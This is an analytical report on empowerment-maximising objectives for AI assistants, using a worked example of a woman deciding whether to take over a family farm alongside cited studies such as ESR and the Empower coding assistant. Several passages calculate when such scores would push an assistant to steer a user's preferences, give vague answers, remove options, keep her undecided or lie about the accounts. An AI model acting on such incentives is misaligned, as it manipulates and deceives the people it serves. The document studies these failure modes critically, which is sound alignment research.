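*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) introduces the method with a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. Putting it online affects attendance, which affects results. The lecturer has a control incentive over attendance because changing it is a means to better results. There is no control incentive over illness, which affects attendance but which the lecturer cannot influence, or over the reviews of the lecturer's latest paper, which have no effect on the test.

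An agent can have a control incentive over a variable X only if its decision can affect X and X affects the score. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) tests for this by comparing two expected scores. The first is the score under an optimal policy. The second is the score if X alone took the value it would have had under a different decision, while everything else followed the optimal policy. If the two differ for every optimal policy, the agent has what the paper calls an instrumental control incentive over X.

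The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the score. Even with such a path, there may be no incentive in a particular case because the numbers cancel out.

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that chooses posts for a user and is scored on clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may raise its score by changing those opinions. For instance, a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. The proposed redesign scores the system on the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The posts can still change what the user thinks, but the change no longer raises the score. This works only if the model leaves out the effect of earlier posts, perhaps because it has learned how many clicks each post would get if shown alone.

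The same test can be applied to Mara's assistant, though this application is the report's own. What the assistant says affects her preferences, and her preferences affect whether she signs. If the designers calculate her empowerment once, before she decides, no arrow runs from her preferences to the score, so the assistant has no control incentive over them. It does have one over her options, because finding a fifth career raises the score and letting an application lapse lowers it.

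Steering can still happen as a side effect. Suppose the assistant fills Mara's evenings with visits to employers because each visit might open another career, and she gradually loses interest in the farm. Her loss of interest adds nothing to the score, but the policy with the best score reliably causes it. Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude such effects from their definition. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive to influence one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. If the actions that open careers are mostly the ones that put Mara off farming, an incentive to influence her careers would produce much the same conversations as an incentive to influence her preferences.

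A designer who finds no path through Mara's preferences has therefore shown that the assistant gains nothing by changing them. The assistant may still change them, and may lose nothing by doing so.

A path in the diagram does not show whether the assistant gains by changing the preferences or by keeping them as they are. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of incentives. Determining an incentive's direction or relative strength requires numbers.

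### Adding up capacity along the path Mara takes

Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train an agent by trial and error, seldom scores a single moment. The agent looks for the policy with the highest total over time, and later scores count for less. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, train a helper to maximise

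C(s₀) + γ C(s₁) + γ² C(s₂) + …

where C(s) measures how much choice another agent, the leader, has in state s. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that shrinks each later score. The states are the ones that the leader actually passes through. Du and colleagues also train their assistant on a discounted sum, with empowerment as one of its terms. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare scores at one fixed state, but point out in a footnote that a deployed objective would add them up over the states visited, and that this can change how a policy scores.

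It changes the answer about steering. The calculation that follows is an original illustration, using Klyubin's capacity at each state and the numbers below.

- At the first step Mara can sign or wait, which is worth 1 bit.
- Signing settles her future, so her capacity at the next step is 0 bits.
- Waiting leaves four careers, each of which she can reliably enter, so her capacity at the next step is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
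- The discount factor is 0.9.
- Left to herself, she would sign with probability 0.7.

If q is the probability that she signs, the expected total is

1 + 0.9 × [q × 0 + (1 − q) × 2] = 2.8 − 1.8q

If the assistant leaves her alone, q = 0.7 and the total is 1.54 bits. If it persuades her until her chance of signing falls to 0.1, the total is 2.62 bits. The assistant gains 1.08 bits by changing her mind, although no one told it that waiting was better and she still has every option.

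The capacity at each state still doesn't depend on Mara's policy, but the total does, because her policy determines which state comes next. What the assistant says affects her preferences, and through them her choice and the capacity she has afterwards. This gives the assistant an incentive to influence her preferences. Under its best available policy, the expected total is 2.62 bits. It would be 1.54 bits if Mara had the preferences she would have had without the conversation and all else stayed the same.

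The assistant might also remove the option, for instance by letting the signing deadline pass. Mara then has nothing to decide at the first step, which scores 0 bits, but she is certain to have the four careers at the next. The total is 0.9 × 2 = 1.80 bits, which is higher than the score for leaving her alone, so an assistant that could not talk to her would have a reason to remove the contract.

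An assistant that can talk to her may do better. Steering beats removal whenever

2.8 − 1.8q > 1.8

which holds when her remaining chance of signing is below 1/1.8, or about 0.56. Moving her from 0.7 to 0.55 is enough. The first choice is worth 1 bit only while both options exist, so the assistant does best if it keeps the contract on the table and makes sure that she is unlikely to sign it. The score protects the option without protecting her use of it.

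The total also penalises steering in the other direction, and it penalises honest answers that make Mara more likely to sign. Suppose she asks how the farm is doing, and a full and accurate answer would raise her chance of signing from 0.7 to 0.9. That would lower the total from 1.54 to 1.18 bits, so the assistant would have a reason to give a vaguer answer or change the subject.

The total depends on q but not on how q came to have its value, so it doesn't distinguish one means of persuasion from another. If an unnoticed cue, slanted framing, a false belief, pressure, selected sound arguments and candid advice each brought Mara's chance of signing to 0.1, all six would score 2.62 bits. But they would rarely be equally effective. Suppose candid advice would bring her chance of signing to 0.5, selected arguments to 0.35 and a lie about the accounts to 0.1. The totals would be 1.90, 2.17 and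 2.62 bits, and the assistant would lie unless the risk that Mara found out and stopped trusting it lowered the later terms enough. Choosing a method by its total is also carelessness in Klenk's sense.

Adding up capacity along the path favours whichever choice leaves more options afterwards, and the incentive to steer grows with the gap between the two branches. If signing left Mara with 1 bit, because she could later lease the land or run a business on it, talking her down to a 0.1 chance of signing would gain 0.54 bits instead of 1.08. If signing left her with the same 2 bits as waiting, the total would be 2.8 bits whatever she did, and the assistant would have no reason to influence her. If the farm opened more possibilities than the careers did, the assistant would have a reason to push her into signing.

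### Treating both steps as one choice

A designer could instead calculate a single capacity for both steps together. Mara can sign, or she can wait and then enter any of four careers, so she can reliably bring about any of five courses of events. Her two-step capacity is therefore log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits.

Talking her out of signing doesn't change the single capacity, so this score neither penalises nor rewards steering. It does penalise removing the farm as an option, which lowers the capacity to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The table compares the scores, but only values in the same column are comparable because each column measures something different.

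| What the assistant does | Mara's chance of signing | First choice only (bits) | Both steps as one capacity (bits) | Total along the path (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 0.7 | 1 | 2.32 | 1.54 |
| Removes the farm option | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| Talks her out of signing | 0.1 | 1 | 2.32 | 2.62 |
| Answers candidly and makes her surer of the farm | 0.9 | 1 | 2.32 | 1.18 |

The two-step capacity can be split into parts that look much like the total. It is greatest when all five courses are equally likely, which puts the probability of signing at 0.2. The first choice then carries about 0.72 bits, and the later choice carries 2 bits in the 80 per cent of cases where she waits:

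0.72 + 0.8 × 2 ≈ 2.32

Apart from discounting, the important difference between the total and the single capacity is their weights. The total uses Mara's own chance of waiting, which the assistant can change, while the single capacity uses a hypothetical chance of 0.8, fixed by the structure of the choice. The single capacity resembles the redesigned score in the clicks example, which no longer depended on opinions the system could influence.

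The single capacity stays neutral only if the designers calculate it before Mara makes the decision that the assistant can influence. Suppose the assistant instead chooses its words today to maximise the capacity she will have tomorrow, after the decision. Her expected capacity tomorrow is 2 × (1 − q), which is 0.6 bits if the assistant leaves her alone and 1.8 bits if it talks her down to q = 0.1. The assistant then has an incentive to steer her again, even without a running total.

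It is also hard to cover a whole life with one calculation. Someone with four actions at each step has more than a million possible sequences over ten steps. Du and colleagues report that existing ways of estimating empowerment are too slow for learning alongside real people and cannot handle long horizons. Designers therefore have a practical reason to use the version that rewards steering, which calculates capacity over a short horizon and uses a discounted sum to account for later steps.

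### When people want to give up options

Signing for the farm, buying a house and taking a vow are option-closing choices, meaning that each leaves a person with fewer possibilities than the alternative would. People often make them because they want the result. *Keep Your Options Open* offers a theory of what organisms do when they have no particular goal, but a person who has found a goal may no longer need some of their options.

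*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns that maximising empowerment may conflict with a person's goal when pursuing that goal limits what else the person can do. For example, a family with a child has fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but the paper says that assistants should not obstruct people from having children for that reason. The paper's own objective instead measures the information in the choices that people actually make.

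Mara's example suggests a less obvious danger than obstruction. An assistant that added up a couple's capacity over the years could make them less likely to have children while leaving them as free to do so as before. It would only need to mention the cost of childcare slightly more often than they would have thought of it themselves.

Franzmeyer and colleagues observed the obstructive version in a simulation. In their Dead End test, the leader has learned to fetch an apple at the end of a short corridor and can reach it without help. The helper is rewarded only for the leader's choice, measured by the variety of places the leader might reach within a set number of moves. When the helper looked only a short way ahead but gave considerable weight to later scores, it blocked the entrance, because a corridor offers few places to go. When it looked further ahead with the same weight on later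 scores, it moved to a distant square and left the corridor open. On the same grid, the empowerment-based assistant designed by Du and colleagues stayed out of the way when it looked one move ahead but blocked the corridor when it looked three or twelve moves ahead. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that this assistant's rough substitute for empowerment also included the helper's own capacity.

This is good evidence that maximising someone's choice can mean keeping them from what they want. It is not evidence of steering, because the researchers froze the leader's policy before training the helper. The helper could block the corridor but could not make the leader lose interest in apples. In Mara's terms, the helper could leave her alone or remove the farm, but it could not talk to her. The experiment did not test whether a helper that could also change the leader's policy would prefer to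 do so, so any answer is a prediction from the arithmetic.

The longer horizon probably worked because the leader could leave the corridor again, so a helper looking far enough ahead could count all the places the leader might reach afterwards. A longer horizon would also work for Mara if she could sell the farm in five years and take up one of the careers then. It would fail if the careers had permanently closed to her by then, because she couldn't reach them however far ahead the helper looked.

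### Whether long-term empowerment serves long-term goals

Some advocates propose that AI systems more capable than people should maximise human empowerment as their main objective, without a detailed model of human values. They argue that money, health, knowledge and influence are useful for almost any long-term goal, so a system that increased people's empowerment would advance their goals, whatever these turned out to be. They also argue that such a system would not lock in values that people might later outgrow.

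Franzmeyer and colleagues make the argument more cautiously. They rely on a theorem by Turner and colleagues, which shows that under certain conditions, an action that leads to more possible states than another is better for most of the rewards an agent might have. They acknowledge that this guarantees nothing about any particular agent. For example, if Mara were equally likely to want any of the five outcomes most, the farm would be her favourite only one time in five, and keeping her other options open would be a sensible bet. But she has already said what she wants, and she is inclined to sign with probability 0.7, so a theorem about most possible rewards is weak evidence about her.

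Critics of the larger proposal object that such an AI would want people to build up resources and never use them. The arithmetic supports this objection when capacity is added up over time. After waiting, Mara has four careers open, but entering one closes the others. If she could delay that choice by one more step and keep all four open, the total would rise by 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 bits, so the assistant that talked her out of the farm would then have a reason to talk her out of choosing a career.

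Advocates concede that empowerment favours saving over spending, but they think many apparent counterexamples trade one kind of power for another. Someone who spends money on an evening with friends has less money but stronger friendships. This is often true, and it shows the risk of ignoring options that are hard to count. But the argument does not cover people who want to commit themselves by giving up options. An environmentalist who asks to be tied to a tree gives up freedom of movement on purpose, because the protest would mean little otherwise.

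The two sides also disagree about the lunar lander. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing. Critics take this as a small example of the whole problem, since landing removes the option of landing elsewhere. Advocates reply that the game is too short to show how an assistant maximising long-term empowerment would act. If the craft had limited fuel and the crew had a mission lasting years on the surface, landing safely would keep more options open than hovering until the fuel ran out.

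The reply is right about that mission, but it works by adding a future in which landing opens options. If a choice closes more options than it opens, considering a longer future makes the conflict worse. The experiment also does not show that every use of empowerment ends in obstruction. At the low weight that Du and colleagues used with real players, participants gave the copilot an average of 4.5 out of 7 for often overriding useful controls when it used empowerment, and 5.35 when it did not. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that a low weight on empowerment made the copilot override useful controls more often.

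Critics and advocates disagree most sharply about changing people's minds. One critic compares an AI that gathers resources and then gives them to a person with an AI that makes the person hungrier for power. Both people may be more powerful by the end of their lives, and the critic doubts that the formula can distinguish the good case from the bad. Advocates answer that the AI has no incentive to change anyone's long-term values, although it might have an incentive to make people discount the future less. They add that a very capable AI could produce wealth itself more easily than it could brainwash someone into producing it.

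The advocates and the critic are each right about a different way of calculating capacity. If the designers calculate it once, in advance, having more resources raises a person's score but wanting power more does not, so the advocates' claim holds. If capacity is added up along the path the person takes, someone who cares more about power tends to score higher, because they more often choose the branch that keeps options open. In that case, the critic's worry is justified.

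The advocates' point about capability is stronger than it may look. Mara's assistant could negotiate a clause that let her leave the farm later with all four careers still available. Signing would then also lead to 2 bits, and the total would be 2.8 bits whatever she chose. That is more than the 2.62 bits from talking her down to 0.1, so the assistant would no longer have a reason to steer her. An assistant that can reopen closed options may therefore not need to discourage people from choosing them. But some commitments cannot come with an exit clause, and even when one is possible, saying a few well-chosen sentences to Mara may take less effort than negotiating with her family.

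Advocates also suggest matching the AI's discount rate to the person's own, so that it stops asking people to sacrifice the present for distant possibilities. In Mara's example this means lowering the discount factor γ. Leaving her alone scores 1 + 0.6γ, removing the farm scores 2γ, and talking her down to 0.1 scores 1 + 1.8γ. Removing the farm scores higher than leaving her alone only when γ is above about 0.71. At 0.7 the totals are 1.42, 1.40 and 2.26 bits, so the assistant no longer has a reason to take the farm away. It still has a reason to talk her out of it, because that scores higher than leaving her alone at any discount factor above zero.

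## Scores based on the choices people actually make

Klyubin's formula counts a career that Mara would never take as fully as one she is about to enter. A designer who finds this wasteful can replace the formula's hypothetical probabilities with the probabilities of Mara's actual choices. The result is called effective empowerment. It depends directly on Mara's preferences, so an assistant can raise or lower even a one-step score by changing them.

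### What effective empowerment measures

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* defines the score for a person and an assistant acting in the same environment:

E = expected value of I(A₀; S⁺ | s₀) + γ I(A₁; S⁺ | s₁) + γ² I(A₂; S⁺ | s₂) + …

Here Aₜ is the person's action at step t, sₜ is the state at that step, and S⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. The discount factor γ also sets the average number of steps, which is about ten when γ is 0.9. Every probability comes from what the person and the assistant actually do. The score is easier to estimate than capacity because the assistant can observe only this actual behaviour.

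In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) distinguish Klyubin's original measure, which they call potential empowerment, from effective empowerment. They illustrate the difference with a hill. An agent that maximises potential empowerment climbs to the top, where many routes lead down, while one that maximises effective empowerment goes down, using different routes.

Effective empowerment does not count options that a person never uses. A fifth career that Mara would never consider raises her capacity after waiting from 2 to 2.32 bits, but it leaves her effective empowerment unchanged. The assistant therefore has no reason to find or protect that career. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* adopts effective empowerment, but its example of the locked-in agent with an unused key fits only the potential measure, because the key adds nothing to the information in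 the agent's actions if the agent never opens the door.

### Estimating the score from behaviour

The method in the 2024 paper, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), trains two predictors on recorded behaviour. Each tries to pick out the state that really followed a given moment from a batch that also contains states from other moments. The first predictor sees the current state, the assistant's action and the person's action. The second sees the same things except the person's action. After training, the difference between their scores for the state that followed approximates, up to a constant:

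log [ P(S⁺ | state, both actions) / P(S⁺ | state, assistant's action) ]

This quantity is large when knowing the person's action makes the outcome much easier to predict. ESR uses it as the assistant's reward, and its average is the mutual information in the definition.

Suppose signing and waiting lead to different outcomes and Mara signs with probability 0.7. When she signs, the assistant's reward is log₂(1/0.7) ≈ 0.51 bits. When she waits, it is log₂(1/0.3) ≈ 1.74 bits. The average is 0.88 bits. The reward is higher for the choice she makes less often.

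The researchers first tested ESR on Du and colleagues' grid, where the assistant moves blocks out of a simulated person's way. With two blocks, ESR learned more slowly than Du and colleagues' method but ended up doing about as well. With five, seven or ten blocks, ESR earned much more reward than the older method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

The second test used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The simulated cook was a program trained to imitate recorded play, and the assistant moved ingredients and dishes around the kitchen. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

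| Kitchen | ESR | Inferring the cook's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

ESR beat the random assistant by 21 to 40 per cent, and neither of the other trained assistants came close. In Coordination Ring it learned to wait until the cook put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full. It followed the cook's lead because that gave the cook's action more effect.

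The people were simulated and the assistant could not talk to them, so it could raise the score only by making their actions more effective. An assistant that can talk could also raise the score by changing which actions a person takes.

### Why indecision scores higher than conviction

Mutual information splits into two parts, which *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses to explain what the score rewards:

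I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is high when the person's behaviour leads to a wide variety of states. The second is low when each action has a predictable result. An assistant can therefore raise the score by making actions more reliable, which helps the person, but it can also raise it by making the person's behaviour more varied.

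If two actions reliably lead to two different outcomes, the second term is zero and the score depends only on how varied the person's choices are. Someone who picks the first action 90 per cent of the time scores 0.47 bits. An undecided person, who picks each action half of the time, scores 1 bit. Someone who always picks the same action scores 0, although all three people have a capacity of 1 bit.

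An assistant can sometimes raise a person's score more by making them undecided than by helping them. Suppose that each of two switches produces the other's result one time in ten, and that a person uses the first switch 90 per cent of the time. Their score is 0.21 bits. Repairing both switches raises it to 0.47 bits. Leaving the switches faulty but making the person equally likely to use either one raises it to 0.53 bits, so an assistant that maximises the score and could do only one of these would make the person undecided.

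Adding up the score along Mara's path changes which degree of indecision yields the highest score. As before, the discount factor is 0.9, signing ends her choices, and waiting leads to four careers. To keep the arithmetic short, each action's score depends only on the next state.

| Mara's chance of signing | Total if the four careers attract her equally (bits) | Total if she would certainly become a vet (bits) |
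|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.7 | 1.42 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.22 | 2.16 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 2.09 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 1.80 | 0 |

If the careers attract her equally, the assistant scores highest by making her unlikely to sign but still undecided. If she is set on becoming a vet, the later choice of career adds nothing to the score, and the assistant scores highest when she is evenly split over the farm. It can then raise the score further by making her unsure about being a vet. The paper's warning about families who want children therefore applies to its own score too, since a couple who have made up their minds score lower than a couple who keep hesitating.

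Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe maximising this kind of information as the opposite of pursuing a goal. If someone consistently pursues a known goal, their actions are predictable and so carry no further information. Maximising the information requires randomness, which a person pursuing a goal tends to avoid.

The problem is milder if the probabilities describe many users together. Suppose half of an assistant's users firmly want to take over a family farm, half firmly want to leave, and the assistant cannot tell them apart. Their pooled score is 1 bit, although every user is sure. Turning every user against farming would lower it to 0, so the pooled score penalises an assistant that pushes everyone the same way. But the pooled score can also reward steering. If 90 users in 100 would sign, the assistant raises the score from 0.47 to 1 bit by talking 40 of them out of it. Pooling also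 works only while the state contains no evidence of what each user wants, and an assistant that has talked with Mara for a week has plenty.

### A person who obeys every message

Effective empowerment varies with the human policy, so it may be able to detect an assistant that has taken over someone's decisions, depending on what the designer puts in the state.

Suppose an assistant tosses a coin and tells a person which of two buttons to press. The person always obeys, and each button reliably produces a different result. If the state leaves out the message, the person seems to choose each button half the time, so the score is 1 bit. If the state includes the message, the message determines which button the person presses, so the press adds no information and the score is 0.

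Including the message therefore removes the puppet's credit for obeying it, but does not distinguish the puppet from someone with firm convictions who ignores the message and always presses the first button.

| Person | Message left out (bits) | Message included (bits) | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every message | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ignores the message and is undecided | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ignores the message and always presses the first button | 0 | 0 | 1 |

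If the calculation leaves out the message, the score can be positive even when people have no influence. Suppose neither button is connected to anything, and the assistant produces the announced result itself. An obedient person's press still matches the result every time, so the score is 1 bit although the capacity is 0. Mutual information calculated from behaviour measures how well actions and results match, whatever the cause. Including the message corrects the error, because the message already predicts the result and the press adds no information.

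ESR partly makes this correction. Both of its predictors take the assistant's current action as input, so obeying a message sent in that same step would not raise a person's score. Obeying an earlier message would still raise it unless the state recorded that message. The paper warns that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might exploit the score. For example, if Mara's assistant kept no record of what it had told her, her obedience would look like her own influence.

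A different quantity, plasticity, distinguishes the puppet from the firm person. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines plasticity as the extent to which what an agent observes shapes what it does. The paper proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, which is the influence the environment has over the agent. In the button example, the messages carry 1 bit of information about what the puppet does and none about what the firm person does. But low plasticity is not a sensible goal in itself, since someone who acts on good advice is plastic too. The paper also suggests that anything without plasticity is not an agent.

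### What the link to reward assumes

Part of the case for effective empowerment is a theorem that connects it to what people want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves that, when γ is close enough to 1:

√E ≤ (β / e) × J

J is the person's average reward, and e is about 2.72. β describes how strongly the person favours better actions. At β = 0 the person would choose at random, and as β grows the best action becomes more likely. Rearranging the formula shows that J is at least (e/β)√E, so a high score E guarantees some reward, but quadrupling the score only doubles the guaranteed minimum.

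The proof first shows that, over a long enough horizon, a person's actions carry no more information about where they end up than about what they want, because what they want determines how they behave. It then shows that their actions carry information about what they want only if some options are better for them than others, since a person who gains nothing by choosing well acts almost at random. So if a person's actions are informative about where they end up, that person gains something by choosing well.

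The theorem assumes that the person could eventually reach every state. It also assumes that rewards are spread uniformly, so no state is more likely than another to be what people want. The paper notes that most other distributions would need a correction favouring the states that people more often value.

Ji and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2024 paper, have since shown how much the second assumption matters. They prove a similar guarantee for worlds with a finite number of states, again using rewards that treat all states alike. They also show that, without that condition, a state can offer an arbitrarily large amount of information while an agent there has almost no ability to adapt to the rewards that matter. A designer who wants the guarantee must therefore know something about what people want, even though empowerment was supposed to make such knowledge unnecessary.

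Even if people's wants are spread perfectly uniformly, the theorem gives an assistant no reason to leave those wants alone. It draws each person's rewards from a fixed distribution, which the assistant's behaviour doesn't affect. Suppose Mara firmly wants the farm and her cousin firmly wants to be a vet, and the assistant talks each of them into the other's ambition. The overall spread of wants is unchanged, so the theorem gives the same guarantee, although the assistant has steered both of them. If the assistant instead talked both into whichever ambition was easier to satisfy, the spread would change and the theorem would no longer apply.

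Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a related result about swapping outcomes instead of wants. In their example, a person has one of two goals, and the interface delivers the intended outcome 90 per cent of the time. The outcome then carries 0.9 bits of information about the person's goal. If someone rewires the interface so that each goal produces the other's outcome, the information is still 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want. The 2024 theorem avoids this problem by assuming that people respond sensibly to whatever the assistant does, so they would learn to press the other button. That assumption doesn't help when the assistant changes the person's goal.

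### A coding assistant that learns from finished text

Ellis and colleagues describe their coding assistant as the first language-model agent trained on an empowerment objective. Their method, Empower, uses finished programs instead of trial and error with a person. It cuts a program at a random point, and a language model estimates the probability of the text that followed, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Empower keeps the longest continuation whose total probability stays above 2^−η, where the designer chooses η. The assistant learns to write that continuation and then stop.

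Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.5. Their running products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.46. With η = 0.32 the threshold is about 0.80, so the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

Uncertainty about a programmer's next token sets an upper bound on effective empowerment, because the token can't carry more information about the later program than that uncertainty. Predictable text therefore gives the programmer little influence, and the assistant may as well write it. But a token can be hard to predict and still have little influence. A variable's name, for example, may be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does. Empower finds the places where a programmer's next step is uncertain, and these can include choices that don't matter.

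In the double-blind study by Ellis and colleagues, 18 participants each worked on a programming problem alone for 25 minutes, then for up to 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was a language model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
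| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Participants accepted Empower's suggestions at a 31 per cent higher rate than the untrained model's, and Empower made 38 per cent fewer suggestions. Participants also tended to rate its suggestions as more relevant, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Multiplying the average acceptance rate by the average number of suggestions gives roughly 17 accepted suggestions per person with Empower and 21 with the untrained model. Empower's suggestions were about half as long, so it probably contributed much less text to the finished programs. This supports the claim that it leaves more of the work to the programmer, although acceptance rates alone cannot show whether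 it steered anyone.

The researchers also ran tests in which a language model simulated the programmer, accepting or rejecting each suggestion and then adding a few tokens of its own. They report that Empower raised this simulated coder's success rate by 192 per cent over a baseline trained to write a fixed length of text. In one comparison, the coder solved 28.2 per cent of 554 problems with Empower and 9.7 per cent with the baseline, a gap of about that size. But the coder solved 17.0 per cent using the same assistant without extra training, so part of the gap came from the baseline's training making it worse. With another assistant model, the coder solved 21.8 per cent using Empower and 19.8 per cent using the best version without extra training. Empower still had the highest success rate in every comparison.

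Empower trains on text that the programmer finished writing before training began. This is its most important feature for the question of steering, because nothing the assistant writes during training can change what the programmer wanted. In a causal influence diagram, no path runs from the assistant's suggestions through the person's preferences to the training score. ESR learns from how the person acts after the assistant does, so it has such a path wherever the assistant can affect preferences.

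Training on users' ratings also creates a path of this kind. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users sometimes give favourable ratings to conversations that could disempower them. Preference models, which predict such ratings and help to train assistants, also sometimes favoured the disempowering response over an available alternative. The preference models were tested on 360 artificial prompts, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Empower doesn't need ratings, so its training cannot reward an assistant for pleasing people in this way.

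In these experiments, though, a language model standing in for human programmers wrote the finished programs used for training, so the assistant learned what that model tends to write. The researchers also chose the version for the human study after a pilot in which participants tended to prefer it. Choosing among a few settings exerts much weaker pressure than training on ratings, but a developer who repeatedly kept whichever version users liked best would gradually bring back the incentive that Empower removes.

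An assistant's suggestions can influence people whether or not training rewarded that influence. A suggestion appears before the programmer has written the next line, and accepting it takes less effort than writing something else. A programmer who slightly preferred an unusual design may accept the common one because it is already on the screen. If developers later train the assistant on the resulting programs, the common design will look even more predictable, and the assistant will suggest it more often.

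How much this can happen depends on the threshold. The simulated tests used η = 0.32, but the human study used η = 4, which sets the threshold at 1/16. Three successive choices between two equally likely alternatives have a combined probability of 1/8, which is above the threshold, so a training example at that setting could include all three. The assistant would then learn to keep writing past points where the programmer had a real decision to make.

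Ellis and colleagues expect the approach to be useful for writing assistance too. Suppose Mara starts a letter to her parents with "I have thought about the farm, and I". An assistant with a strict threshold would probably stop, because the next words depend on her decision, but one with a looser threshold might suggest the most common ending for such letters. Its training did not reward it for any particular answer, but she would still see a finished sentence that she could accept by pressing a key.

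## Scores based on the goals people could pursue

An assistant can raise a person's capacity by giving them influence over things that nobody wants to influence. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which a person has four possible goals and three steps to act. If the assistant connects the person's controls to a board of seven switches that are irrelevant to every goal, the person's capacity is 9 bits. If it connects the controls to the goals, the person can attain whichever goal they want, but their capacity is only about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises capacity therefore connects the controls to the switches.

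Goal-based power avoids this mistake because it scores only how reliably a person could attain possible goals. Heitzig and Potham proposed the measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and revised it in August 2026. The switchboard gets the lowest possible score because it leaves every goal out of reach. Since the measure depends on how well people pursue their goals, it can penalise an assistant for misleading them, but it can also reward a falsehood that helps them.

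### How the score is built

The designers start with a list of possible goals. A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which Mara runs the farm. The assistant has a model of how a person who held any given goal would behave, but it forms no belief about which goal the person actually holds.

For each goal, the attainment capability C is roughly the probability that a person pursuing it would attain it, reduced a little for each step of delay. C is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the person has no chance of reaching it. Individual power combines these values:

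I = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + C₃^ζ + …)

The sum covers every goal on the list, and ζ (zeta) is greater than 1. Someone who can attain any of k goals immediately and for certain has log₂ k bits of power.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from a set of axioms. One axiom, neutrality, requires the score to depend only on the attainment values, not on which goal has which value. Another requires that adding an unattainable goal does not change the score. The logarithm follows from the requirement that power in two unconnected areas of life adds up. To reflect a preference for reliability, the score must rise when attainment shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, which requires ζ to be above 1. With ζ = 2, the value favoured in the papers, a choice between two certain outcomes scores 1 bit, and a choice between two coin tosses that lead to four different outcomes scores log₂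 (4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

An assistant that raises one person's power may lower someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tested this on grids that contained a user and a bystander. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues summarise the result, an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of the environments. Heitzig and Potham therefore combine individual scores in a way that favours people with little power:

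P = −log₂ (2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

Here ξ (xi) sets how strongly the score protects the least powerful. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit of power each give P = 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits, P stays below zero however much the other gains.

The long-term score combines the values of P at successive moments, giving extra weight to moments when people have little power and less weight to the distant future. The assistant favours actions with higher long-term scores but does not always choose the highest. Heitzig and Potham call this soft maximisation, and use it because the assistant's world model may be wrong and the measure may miss some aspects of power. According to an abstract for a talk by Heitzig, published by GSAI Seminar (2025), even full maximisation would guarantee against disempowering humanity only relative to that world model and this definition of power.

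### Changing a goal and misleading someone about it

Suppose Mara's list has four goals: running the farm, becoming a vet, becoming a bookkeeper and becoming a teacher. Left alone, she would attain whichever one she pursued with probability 0.5. The table gives original examples of what happens to her score, with ζ = 2, if the assistant changes her goal or tells her something false.

| What the assistant does | Chance of attaining each goal if she pursued it | Sum of squares | Power (bits) |
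|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Talks her out of wanting the farm and into wanting to be a vet | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Tells her that all the deadlines are later than they are | 0.2 | 0.16 | −2.64 |
| Tells her falsely that people with her record nearly always succeed, which makes her persevere | 0.9 | 3.24 | 1.70 |

The 2026 version also requires the present state to satisfy some goal, which adds 1 to each sum. The scores become 1.00, 1.00, 0.21 and 2.08 bits, in the same order.

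Changing Mara's goal does not change her power, because each C describes what would happen if she pursued a particular goal, whether or not she does. The assistant therefore neither gains nor loses by replacing her goal, whether it uses a cue she doesn't notice or candid advice. The same is true when capacity is calculated once, in advance.

The false deadlines lower her goal-based power by 2.64 bits, because she would miss the deadline whichever goal she pursued. In this respect goal-based power improves on capacity, which the lie would leave unchanged.

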